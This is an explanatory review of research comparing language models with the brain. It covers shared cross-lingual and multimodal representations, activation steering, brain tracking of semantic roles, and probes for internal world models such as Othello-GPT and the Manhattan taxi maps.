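The researchers extended both tests to other kinds of input. The vector for "5+3" was similar to that for "five plus three", as expected, since the individual symbols have similar meanings. But it was also more similar to the vector for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different value, so the model represents something about the result. When Llama 3 was about to produce a number, the numeral and the English word were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the numeral became more probable. The bias towards English was therefore weaker than in the Chinese test.

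In Python code, a comma between the items of a list often plays the role of "and". At 6,923 such commas, Llama 2's middle-layer representations were closer to "and" than to "or", "not" or the token that came next. Before the model filled in a value for a function, its early and middle-layer representations were closer to the English name for that value's role, such as "start" or "end", than to the value itself.

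Sentences and their logical structures allowed a stricter test, because the researchers could change the meaning while keeping the same words. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", they swapped the two names in the logical structure, so that Evelyn became the seller. In the Llama models, the sentence was closer to the correct structure than to the swapped one. BLOOM did little better than chance. The shared space can therefore include some information about roles as well as topics, but not in every model that matches translations.

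For pictures, the researchers tested LLaVA and Chameleon, two models that take both images and text. Both represented each of 1,000 photographs as closer to its own caption than to other captions. Chameleon is the cleaner evidence, because LLaVA receives its images through CLIP, a vision model already trained to match pictures with text. When LLaVA saw plain red, green, blue or black images, the closest token in its middle layers was the right colour word in slightly over 20% of cases at best. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, but the closest token was still usually something else. SALMONN, a model for sound and text, likewise represented recordings, such as a duck quacking, as closer to their own labels than to others.

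### Steering one format through another

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these similar vectors or whether they are just a by-product of training, by altering them during processing. They calculated the difference between a model's activations for "Good" and "Bad", then added it while Llama 3 was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. This made the continuation more positive or more negative, depending on the direction of the change. English words worked about as well as words in the language of the text, with little loss of fluency.

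In other experiments, they used English words to change how the models handled sums, code and images:

| Input | Change to the activations | Intended result | Success at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 846 sums, such as "4=1+3" | Shift from "three" towards "two" | "4=1+2+1" | over 90% |
| 159 Python calls of the form range(end) | Shift from "end" towards "start" | range(0, end) | 67% |
| 48 tests with two-colour images | Replace one colour with the direction for another colour word | The model names the new colour and the unchanged one | over 80% |

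The result for sums is the most informative because it shows that later processing took the changed number into account. After the intervention, the model wrote "2" and then added "+1" to make the total correct. If the intervention had only made "2" more likely, the total would have been wrong. In the image test, the second colour served as a control, because a general bias towards the new colour word would have changed the answers for both colours. The researchers also shifted SALMONN's activations for animal sounds towards the names of other animals, which changed how likely the model was to call the animal a mammal.

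These results show that later layers use the shared directions. However, they come from the strengths and layers that worked best, and they concern simple contrasts such as good and bad or one colour and another. They show that English can influence the processing of another format, but not that the model needs English to process it.

### One story in three languages

Brain recordings allow a similar comparison between languages. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, analysed fMRI scans of 227 people. The main group was the 112 people Yang and colleagues studied, who each listened to *The Little Prince* in Chinese, English or French. Guo and colleagues took 24 sentences from each of nine parts of the story and measured how much the brain's responses to each pair of sentences differed. They then used RSA to test whether the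 same pairs produced very different responses in all three languages.

The patterns were similar across languages to some extent. Each individual's pattern correlated positively with the average pattern in each other language, although different people had heard each version. The differences between abstract and concrete sentences, and between social and non-social ones, also had similar directions across languages. The agreement was weakest in areas for sensation and movement and increased towards areas that combine information. Across 400 parts of the cortex, this agreement correlated at 0.80 with an established map that runs from the sensory and motor areas to the areas furthest removed from them.

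This gradient is compatible with a semantic hub but doesn't show where one is. The areas with the strongest agreement extended well beyond the anterior temporal lobes, and they were more closely associated with hearing, speech and language than the top of the established map was.

Some of the agreement could also arise without shared meaning. A sentence that is long in English tends to be long in Chinese, and sentences that are close together in one version are close together in the others. Length and position are the features that explained so much in the reanalysis by Hadidi and colleagues. To test the effect of timing, Guo and colleagues compared the real data with randomised recordings that kept the smoothness of the brain signal, and found higher agreement in the real data. They adjusted for sentence length when comparing directions such as abstract to concrete, but describe no such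 adjustment for the distances between sentences.

The study also tried to reconstruct what people had heard or read. Its decoder learned to convert brain activity into vectors from layer 20 of a small version of BLOOM. BLOOM then generated possible next words, and the decoder kept the sequences whose vectors best matched those it had predicted from brain activity. In all six combinations of training and test language, decoders trained on one language produced text closer to the original than random selection did. A decoder trained on Chinese listeners also helped identify which of 12 passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* native French speakers were hearing, in French or in English, more accurately than an untrained network did.

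This works only if people respond similarly to the same content in different languages and BLOOM gives that content similar vectors. The decoding results therefore support a shared space in both the brain and BLOOM, though perhaps only for broad topics. The direct comparison of brain responses is better evidence about the brain because it doesn't depend on BLOOM. The study covers only three languages so far.

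### Paraphrases and generated pictures

If the language network represents meaning apart from wording, researchers should be able to predict its response to a sentence from a different sentence with the same meaning. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning*, using brain recordings of people reading. They had Google's Gemini write 70 paraphrases of each sentence and averaged the paraphrases' language-model vectors. Averages of five or fewer paraphrases predicted brain activity less well than the original sentence did, but averages of more than five sometimes predicted it better.

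They also generated 100 pictures for each sentence and gave them to vision models. A single picture predicted the response less well than the sentence did, but averages over many pictures sometimes predicted it as well as or better than the vectors of certain language models. The researchers concluded that the language network contains highly abstract representations of meaning.

Averaging may simply give a cleaner estimate of the sentence's topic, because it removes many of the details that each paraphrase or picture adds. Pictures of separate content words, such as "boy" and "pancakes", also predicted responses about as well as some language models did. This fits the finding by Kauf and colleagues that content words matter more than word order. The evidence for independence from exact wording is fairly good, but it doesn't show that what the paraphrases and pictures share is a complete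 sentence meaning.

Saha and colleagues obtained their best predictions from paraphrases with added background knowledge, such as mentioning maple syrup for "I had a pancake". They infer that the language system represents more than the sentence states. This fits poorly with Casto and colleagues' view that the language network's understanding is shallow. But the added words may also have helped the language model produce a more informative vector. In that case, the improvement reflects a weakness in the model's original vector more than a strength of the brain's language network.

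### Where the hub analogy breaks down

Wu and colleagues suggest that brains and language models may both develop a hub because both have limited resources. Sharing one representation uses fewer resources than learning the same fact separately for every format. This is plausible, but similar limits can lead to quite different solutions.

The brain's proposed hub is a particular region with connections to and from the spokes, and it stays largely inactive during equally difficult tasks that don't involve meaning. In a transformer, the "hub" is a band of layers that every token passes through whatever the task, so activity there isn't evidence of semantic processing in particular. The spokes of a model trained only on text, such as English, Chinese and Python, are also all sequences of tokens, whereas the brain's hub joins sight, sound, touch and action. Only the experiments with images and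 sounds address that kind of joining, and they used models trained on those inputs.

Another difference is that a model's shared space can favour the language that dominates its training data, whereas on the graded account the centre of the brain's hub favours no kind of input. In Llama, the words closest to the representations in the shared space are English even when the text is Chinese, and Wu and colleagues warn that this could carry biases from English material into other languages. BLOOM shows that a shared space can exist without favouring the dominant language. Numbers don't fit the analogy well either, since the models process sums partly through the shared space but people with semantic dementia keep simple knowledge of numbers.

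Semantic dementia has no established counterpart in language models. *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* simulates the disease, but in a network built to resemble the brain. Wu and colleagues steered the shared space without damaging it. A closer test would damage it gradually and check whether the model loses the same concepts in Chinese, English and pictures, loses rare and specific ones first, and still writes fluent sentences. The pace of the damage would matter, because in simulations that Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe, gradual damage to the hub affected all categories alike, whereas sudden damage followed by retraining left knowledge of animals worse than knowledge of man-made things. If a damaged language model lost "poodle" in Chinese but kept it in English and in pictures, its shared space would connect the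 formats but would not be the store of concepts that the hub-and-spoke theory describes.

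## Who did what to whom: sentence structure in models and in the brain

In linguistics, a participant's semantic role is the part it plays in an event. In "the dog bit the man", the dog is the agent, which does the biting, and the man is the patient, which undergoes it. The same role can appear in different grammatical positions. In "the man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject but is still the patient.

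Working out who did what to whom is one of the simplest forms of composition, yet most comparisons of models and brains can't test it. In ordinary stories, sentences with different meanings nearly always contain different words, so a model can match the brain fairly well by tracking which words appear. Kauf and colleagues found that this is mostly what GPT-2 XL does.

There is independent evidence that the brain tracks roles. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, describes a 2015 imaging study in which neighbouring parts of the left temporal cortex separately tracked the agent of an action and its recipient. 季 (2026), in *大脑如何构建句子？*, describes recordings of 579 single neurons in eight patients during natural conversation. About 9% of the neurons responded to a word's part of speech, and others tracked which words depend on which. Most handled either sentence structure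 or word meaning, and very few handled both. These patients were producing sentences, and grammatical dependencies aren't semantic roles, but the recordings make it plausible that the brain represents structure partly separately from vocabulary.

### Sentences that reuse the same words

*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025, revised May 2026) uses 108 sentences written to separate structure from vocabulary. Each of the six sets of 18 starts from a base sentence, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add details of time, place or manner, which introduces new words but leaves the event much the same. Others replace the subject, the verb or an object. The critical variants, which the researchers call "swapped", put the same nouns into different roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

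The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs (108 × 107 / 2). In 4,860 of these, the two sentences come from different sets and share few words. In the other 918 pairs (6 × 18 × 17 / 2), both sentences come from the same set, so they are much harder to tell apart by vocabulary.

Thirty people read the sentences one at a time in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most hospital scanners and can resolve smaller voxels. The researchers showed each sentence four times and occasionally asked about its meaning to check that people were paying attention. They then used RSA to compare how the pairs ranked by similarity in brain activity and in each model, controlling for differences in sentence length.

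### Four representations of a sentence

The simplest model averages fixed word vectors, leaving out words like "the" and "to". An average doesn't depend on order, so the cameraman sentence and its swapped version get exactly the same vector.

The second kind of model is a transformer that produces one vector for the whole sentence. Fodor and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each of five transformers, and their main result is the average. The five are ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and an OpenAI embedding model, none of which is a chatbot. The news site Infobae wrote that the study compared eight transformers, but it may have counted some that the researchers tested but left out of the average, such as Llama 3.

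The third model turns a sentence into a graph of concepts joined by labelled links. For "the dog bit the man", one link makes the dog the agent of the biting, and another makes the man the patient. The similarity of two sentences depends on how many three-part pieces their graphs share. Swapping the dog and the man keeps the concepts but changes the links, so the similarity falls.

The fourth model is a hybrid with a separate vector for each role. Fodor and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the words of every sentence into eight roles: verb, agent, patient, theme (roughly, the thing that an action moves or concerns), time, manner, location and trajectory. They averaged the word vectors within each role and compared two sentences role by role:

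similarity = Σ w(r) s(r) / Σ w(r)

If both sentences contain role r, s(r) is 0.5 plus the cosine similarity of their vectors for that role. If only one sentence contains it, s(r) is 0. The weight w(r) is 3 for the verb, 2 for agent, patient and theme, and 0.5 for all other roles. The researchers took these weights from their earlier work on people's similarity ratings, rather than tuning them to the brain data.

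Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "man" have a cosine similarity of 0.3. When the hybrid compares "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog", the verb scores 1.5, and the agent and the patient each score 0.8. The total is (3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8) / 7 = 1.1, compared with 1.5 for two identical sentences. The averaged word vectors are the same for both sentences.

### Results for all pairs and for similar wording

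Across all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with activity in the language network. The transformers and the averaged words differed by only 0.001. The graph did best, 0.043 ahead of the hybrid. Most of these pairs differ in topic, and any model that represents words at all can distinguish sentences about a film set from sentences about something else.

The 918 pairs within sets gave a very different result. The table also shows how well each model matched the similarity ratings of 486 people who compared the sentences online.

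| Model | Correlation with the language network, 918 pairs | Correlation with people's ratings, 918 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The hybrid matched the brain significantly better than the transformers did, and the transformers matched it significantly better than the averaged words did. Fodor and colleagues had preregistered a prediction of this order. The hybrid and the graph did not differ significantly, and the team had made no prediction about the graph.

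The researchers also tested models that compare only the grammatical trees of two sentences. These matched the brain poorly, because a sentence's tree stays much the same when its words swap roles. A model evidently has to represent which word fills which role as well as the grammatical form.

### What a negative correlation means

A negative correlation means that the pairs a model ranks as more similar tend to be pairs that produce less similar brain responses. It doesn't mean that the model contains less information about the brain than a model with a correlation of zero.

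One variant of the cameraman sentence adds that the event happened quickly and in the morning, and another swaps the roles. In a model that averages words, the swapped variant is closer to the original because it has the same content words. If the brain's response to the original is closer to its response to the variant with added details than to the swapped one, the model has ranked the two pairs in the wrong order. Enough pairs like these produce a negative correlation between the model's similarities and the brain's.

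The sign of the score therefore depends on the choice of sentences. Fodor and colleagues built the sets so that sentences with more words in common are often less similar in meaning. A model that ignored roles would score about zero if word overlap were unrelated to the brain's responses, but in these sets relying on word overlap pushes the score below zero. The score of −0.204 is thus good evidence that the brain's responses reflect more than vocabulary. The transformers' score of −0.045 suggests that their vectors contain enough information about structure to offset most of this effect, but not enough to reverse it.

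### Noise, ratings and the look of a sentence

All the correlations are tiny. A correlation of 0.070 corresponds to about half a percent of the variance in the rankings. Noise in the scans is much of the reason the correlations are so small. The researchers kept any voxel whose responses to repetitions of the same sentence correlated above 0.07 on average, which is a low bar. When they averaged the brain similarities across people before comparing them with the models, the correlations generally grew and the pattern stayed the same. The differences between models seem real, but even the best model explains very little of what the researchers measured.

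A more serious problem is that people's own ratings of the 918 pairs correlated at close to zero with the brain data, lower than the graph and the hybrid did. Unreliable ratings can't explain this, because two halves of the raters agreed almost perfectly (0.954 after a standard correction). If the brain similarities captured what the sentences mean to people, people's judgements of meaning should predict them.

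Fodor and colleagues point to differences between the tasks. The raters saw two sentences side by side and were told to consider the individual words as well as the overall idea. A different group of people read one sentence at a time in the scanner. The table partly fits this explanation, since averaged words correlate positively with the ratings and negatively with the brain similarities. Shared words apparently raised the ratings but did not make the brain responses more alike. But it is still unclear which properties of the sentences the brain similarities reflect.

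Some of the match between the models and the brain may come from how the sentences look on the screen. A peer reviewer of *When word order matters* noted that the models of sentence structure matched the visual cortex best, and that their match with other areas shrank after a control for visual activity. The study also found that any two long sentences produced similar brain responses, whatever they meant. This could favour the hybrid, because a role adds nothing to a pair's score if only one sentence contains it. Two long sentences that both specify time, place and manner will therefore tend to score higher than a long sentence paired with a short one.

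The researchers repeated the analysis, controlling for the length of the shorter sentence in each pair and for similarity in the visual cortex. The four models showed the same pattern each time. The visual control reduced the transformers' correlations much more than the hybrid's, so the sentences' appearance doesn't explain the hybrid's advantage, though it may contribute to the correlations.

The visual control also changed the results for Llama 3, which the researchers analysed layer by layer because it is larger and more recent than most of the other transformers. On the 918 pairs, its first two layers had large negative correlations, the next two had slightly positive ones, and all later layers had moderately negative ones. Over all 5,778 pairs, one of these early layers matched the brain better than any other model did, but the early layers mostly reflected sentence length and appearance.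 With the visual control, Llama 3's best layer was around layer 28, and it scored below the hybrid.

### Shared vocabulary and the choice of similarity measure

Another reviewer objected that the sentences within a set still differ in some words, and recommended strict minimal pairs such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy". Fodor and colleagues replied that they had chosen more varied and natural sentences to compare several kinds of change at once.

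A third reviewer asked for a separate correlation for the swapped pairs, the only ones that keep the words almost constant. The researchers declined, arguing that the comparison between different types of pair is what reveals how a model represents meaning, and that a subset would have less statistical power. Both points are reasonable, but the study therefore gives no separate estimate of how much the swaps contribute to the transformers' poor match. The evidence that swapped roles in particular cause it comes from plots of the similarities, in which transformers place swapped pairs about as close together as pairs with added details.

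The method of comparing two sentences also matters. The same graphs gave a positive correlation using one measure of graph similarity and a negative one using another. A second hybrid, which took its roles from the graphs instead of from GPT-4, also matched the brain poorly. The positive results therefore come from two particular combinations of representation and similarity measure, and other models of sentence structure may do much worse. The transformer results depend less on such choices. Four of the five transformers had negative correlations (DefSent was the exception), and comparing their vectors in a different way changed little.

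### Roles that are present but barely affect similarity

Fodor and colleagues stress that their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles. A vector can contain information that has almost no influence on its similarity to other vectors. Suppose a model describes a sentence with three numbers, for its main words, its roles and any added details:

| Sentence | Main words | Roles | Added details | Cosine similarity to the original |
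|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Roles swapped | 10 | −1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details added | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 |

A probe could perfectly separate the swapped sentence from the original using the second number. But because that number is so small, the swapped sentence has a higher cosine similarity to the original than the sentence with added details does. This model would therefore look unlike the brain under basic RSA, whereas an encoding model could give the second number a large weight.

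*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined the similarities and the hidden information in four transformers: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The study began with 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". Each had a passive version with the same roles ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version with the roles reversed ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the reversed version was closer to the original than the passive version was, but 117 people who rated the sentences judged the passive version closer. Similarity in the models thus followed grammatical form more than roles.

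To look for hidden information, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, using 12 constructions such as "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the milk that the man gave to the woman". They trained a linear classifier on ten constructions to classify whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient or had them reversed, then tested it on the other two. This is harder than probing for roles in ordinary text, where a classifier can often identify them from plausibility or a simple word-order rule.

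Accuracy with the models' hidden units was mostly below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The fifth layer of GPT-2 gave the best result, but accuracy there ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out, so the classifier had probably not found a general representation of roles.

Attention gave a clearer result. Using only the weights of one attention head in BERT, the classifier reached 79%, and it did about equally well however much the two constructions differed. In most constructions, this head directs more attention from the verb to the agent than to the patient, wherever the two appear in the sentence. It was the best of 144 heads, but several others also did well. Denning and colleagues could analyse attention only in BERT, because their method needs attention in both directions and the other three models attend only to earlier words.

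So BERT works out roles while passing information between words, but the vector for the whole sentence keeps little of that information. Some of it may be stored at other words, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The four models are also fairly old, and Denning and colleagues chose versions trained only to predict words. They didn't switch off the head, so they can't say whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

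Roles do somewhat affect similarity when sentences differ little in grammar. For pairs of constructions that differed in only one grammatical feature, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon represented sentences with the same roles as more alike than sentences with reversed roles. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that the Llama models placed a sentence closer to its correct logical structure than to one with the names swapped.

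A model that answers questions can attend to every word of both sentences before it responds, rather than relying on one vector per sentence. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of each pair, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 on the 918 pairs and 0.616 on all pairs, higher than any other model they tested. This shows that GPT-4 can use roles when a task requires them, but not that its internal organisation is brain-like, especially since the human ratings it matched hardly correlated with the brain data.

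The hybrid, which best matched the brain on the 918 pairs, depends on the same ability, because a transformer, GPT-4, assigned the roles for all 108 sentences. Its advantage over the five transformers came from keeping the role information in separate vectors and giving the main roles large weights in the comparison.

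## Probing models for the situation a text describes

To follow a story, a reader must track how each event changes what is true, as well as understand who did what to whom in each sentence. If Anna moves her keys from a drawer to her bag, a reader knows that the drawer no longer holds them, even if the text never mentions the drawer again. Psychologists call this mental record of where people and things are, and what state they are in, a situation model. It is separate from memory for the wording, since two very different texts can describe the same situation.

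Researchers know less about where the brain keeps such a model than about where it processes sentences. One candidate is the default network, which seems to help people follow stories. Another is the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which draws on the work of the memory researcher Howard Eichenbaum, hippocampal activity links items, places and events, so that part of a memory can bring back the rest.

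The best-known hippocampal codes represent physical space, and researchers discovered them in rodents. A place cell fires when the animal is at a particular spot. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many spots that form a regular lattice across the floor. An animal can update its estimate of its position by adding up its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration.

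A reader might use the same cells to follow a character through a house, but this is conjecture. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, note that people with major hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech. The hippocampus therefore can't be necessary for ordinary comprehension, though it may still help readers follow longer or more complicated events.

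### Chests, keys and beakers

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for situation models in two transformers, BART and T5. One of their examples describes a chest that contains only an old key. After "You pick up the key", the chest is empty, so the player can't then take an apple out of it.

The researchers borrowed a definition from linguistics, in which a situation assigns true or false to every proposition, such as "the chest is empty". A text usually leaves some propositions open, so several situations are consistent with it. A proposition is labeled true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. The researchers trained a linear probe to recover these labels from the model's vectors for the words that mention each object.

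The researchers used two kinds of text: instructions for pouring, draining and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and transcripts of simple text-adventure games. They fine-tuned the models to continue such texts, then trained the probe and tested it on new texts. The table shows how often the probe got everything right about an object, and about the whole situation.

| Method | Beakers: single objects | Beakers: whole situation | Games: single objects | Games: whole situation |
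|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a transformer with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

T5's activations clearly contain information about what has changed, but that information is incomplete. For single beakers, the probe did only 13 percentage points better than guessing that nothing had changed, and it recovered the state of all the beakers in only one text in seven. Most of the information came from T5's general training. When T5 had not been fine-tuned, the probe still got 74.1% of single beakers right.

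To test whether the models use this information, the researchers wrote pairs of texts with the same starting state. One text emptied the first beaker, and the other emptied the second. They ran both through the model, then replaced the first text's vectors for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. No text had produced this combination of vectors, yet 75.4% of the instructions that T5 then wrote were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered texts. The effect was weaker in BART.

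### Othello-GPT, from game records to an altered board

Ordinary text contains many clues to what comes next, so it is hard to rule out that a model relies on word associations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, therefore trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. In this board game, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then switch to the player's colour, so a disc may change colour many times during a game.

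The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "C5". The network learned only to predict the next square and never received the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network with random weights. Memorising games can't explain this. When the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, the retrained network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

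To build a probe, the researchers replayed the games to find out what was on each square after each move. They then trained classifiers to label every square as black, white or empty from the network's 512 activations at one layer. Linear probes mislabeled more than 20% of squares. Probes that were small non-linear networks mislabeled as few as 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on a network with random weights always mislabeled at least 25%.

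*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why linear probes had failed. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no linear formula can combine those two facts. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%, which shows that a probe can fail simply because researchers chose the wrong labels.

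A linear probe also makes it easy to alter the board. For each square, it has a direction for each label, and the label whose direction has the largest dot product with the activations wins. To change a square to "mine", one adds a multiple of that direction:

x′ = x + α w(mine)

Suppose there are only two activations, with values (−2, 1), and the directions for square D4 are (1, 0) for "mine" and (−1, 0) for "yours". The scores are −2 for "mine" and 2 for "yours", so D4 belongs to the opponent. Adding 4 × (1, 0) changes the activations to (2, 1). This swaps the two scores without changing the second activation, which may describe something else.

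The new board should change which moves the network predicts. If C4 is mine, D4 is the opponent's and E4 is empty, I can play at E4 because this traps D4. Once D4 is also mine, there is nothing to trap in that row, so the network should stop predicting E4 unless another line makes it legal. Nanda and colleagues tried 1,000 such changes and counted the legal moves that the network missed plus the illegal ones it predicted. The network averaged 2.72 errors per board without the intervention and 0.10 with it. In the original study, a slower method based on the non-linear probe did about as well, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

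The network's internal board doesn't explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello-GPT, so a model doesn't need many layers to form a board that a probe can read.

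The finding has held up in larger models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven model families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and the researchers regard their results as more direct evidence for the hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a network that keeps an internal model of a changing situation. However, Othello-GPT was trained only on games, so it shows that learning to predict can produce such a model but not that it usually does so in language models.

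### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the language model Llama 2 and trained a linear regression to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. For the largest version of the model, with 70 billion parameters, this probe explained 91% of the variance for places not in its training data. It explained only 36% for locations within New York City. Similar probes explained 75% to 89% of the variance in the dates of headlines, artworks and historical figures.

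Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model only represented which country a place is in, the probe could learn the coordinates of France and assign them to every French town. To test this, they left whole countries out of the training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position, which the researchers take as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own. The probes for dates lost much less accuracy when a whole century or decade was left out.

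Some evidence suggests that the model uses these features. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in a smaller Llama 2 model whose activation followed release dates. When they fixed the activation at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted after phrases such as "was written in 19". They conjecture that the features for space and time belong to a larger model of the world.

These probes read out general knowledge that holds in every story, such as where Cairo is, rather than a situation model. A situation model has to record what happens in a particular story, such as that a character has just left Cairo. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing for one by probing for the positions of objects.

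### A map of Manhattan

A network can make nearly perfect predictions without keeping track of anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

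They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both (compression). If they lead to different states, it should allow the continuations that are legal in one state and not in the other (distinction).

The main experiment tested transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which the researchers mapped as 4,580 intersections. The transformers gave a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location, but they did poorly on the new tests. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the models' routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Forced detours also disrupted the models' route planning. The researchers found similar incoherence when they tested models on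 Othello and logic puzzles.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of one of these models, trained on random walks, and reached a different conclusion. At one layer, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the direction for another. In 93% of 200 tests, the model's next move was correct for the new location. Adding directions for random intersections worked in only 8%.

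The model's map was accurate, but the model sometimes tracked the taxi's position on it incorrectly. It has only 1,600 activations per layer for thousands of intersections, so the directions that represent different intersections overlap. Late in a long ride and far from the destination, the signal for the taxi's position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the right one. Many of these errors don't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections represented by similar directions usually allow the same turns.

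Beckmann and colleagues tested the model on rides to destinations much farther away than those in its training data. When they strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of these rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a separate test with forced detours, the share of rides that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. They also found that a model can fail the compression test for reasons other than a confused map. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked, including the 94 that had failed the test, the activations identified the correct shared intersection.

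This finding does not extend to all the taxi models. In a model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with 90% accuracy, and the model completed none of the detours. In one trained on slightly varied shortest routes, they could identify 17.1% of intersections with that accuracy, and the model completed 0.2% of the detours. Vafa and colleagues therefore seem to be right about these models, and the training data largely determined whether a usable map developed.

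Language models can learn representations from the text in front of them but sometimes fail to use them when needed, according to a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues that Beckmann and colleagues cite. A wrong answer about a story is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't tracked the story, nor is a successful probe strong evidence that the model will answer correctly.

### What a successful probe leaves open

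Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful probe may learn a task itself, with little help from the model. To measure this, they train the same probe on a control task that gives each word a random label. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, for example, the control might label every "dog" a verb and every "run" an adjective. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them.

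selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 20 points. One with 88% and 40% has a selectivity of 48 points, so it is better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than non-linear ones with similar accuracy. But linear probes can miss information that isn't encoded linearly, as with the black and white labels in Othello. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses a compromise, a non-linear probe with a single layer of 50 neurons.

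The control task has to suit the question. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the target values, such as the locations of cities, and calculated how much lower the probe's error was with the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model reach an answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising how early a state is. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes given the real labels still did better, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

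*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't contain information about random labels. If every "dog" has the same random label, activations that identify the word "dog" help with the control task. The paper reports a probing method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite.

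Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three conditions that Harding (2023) proposed for calling a pattern of activity a representation. The pattern must carry information about something, the system must use that information for a task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age, but the tree does not use them to keep track of it.

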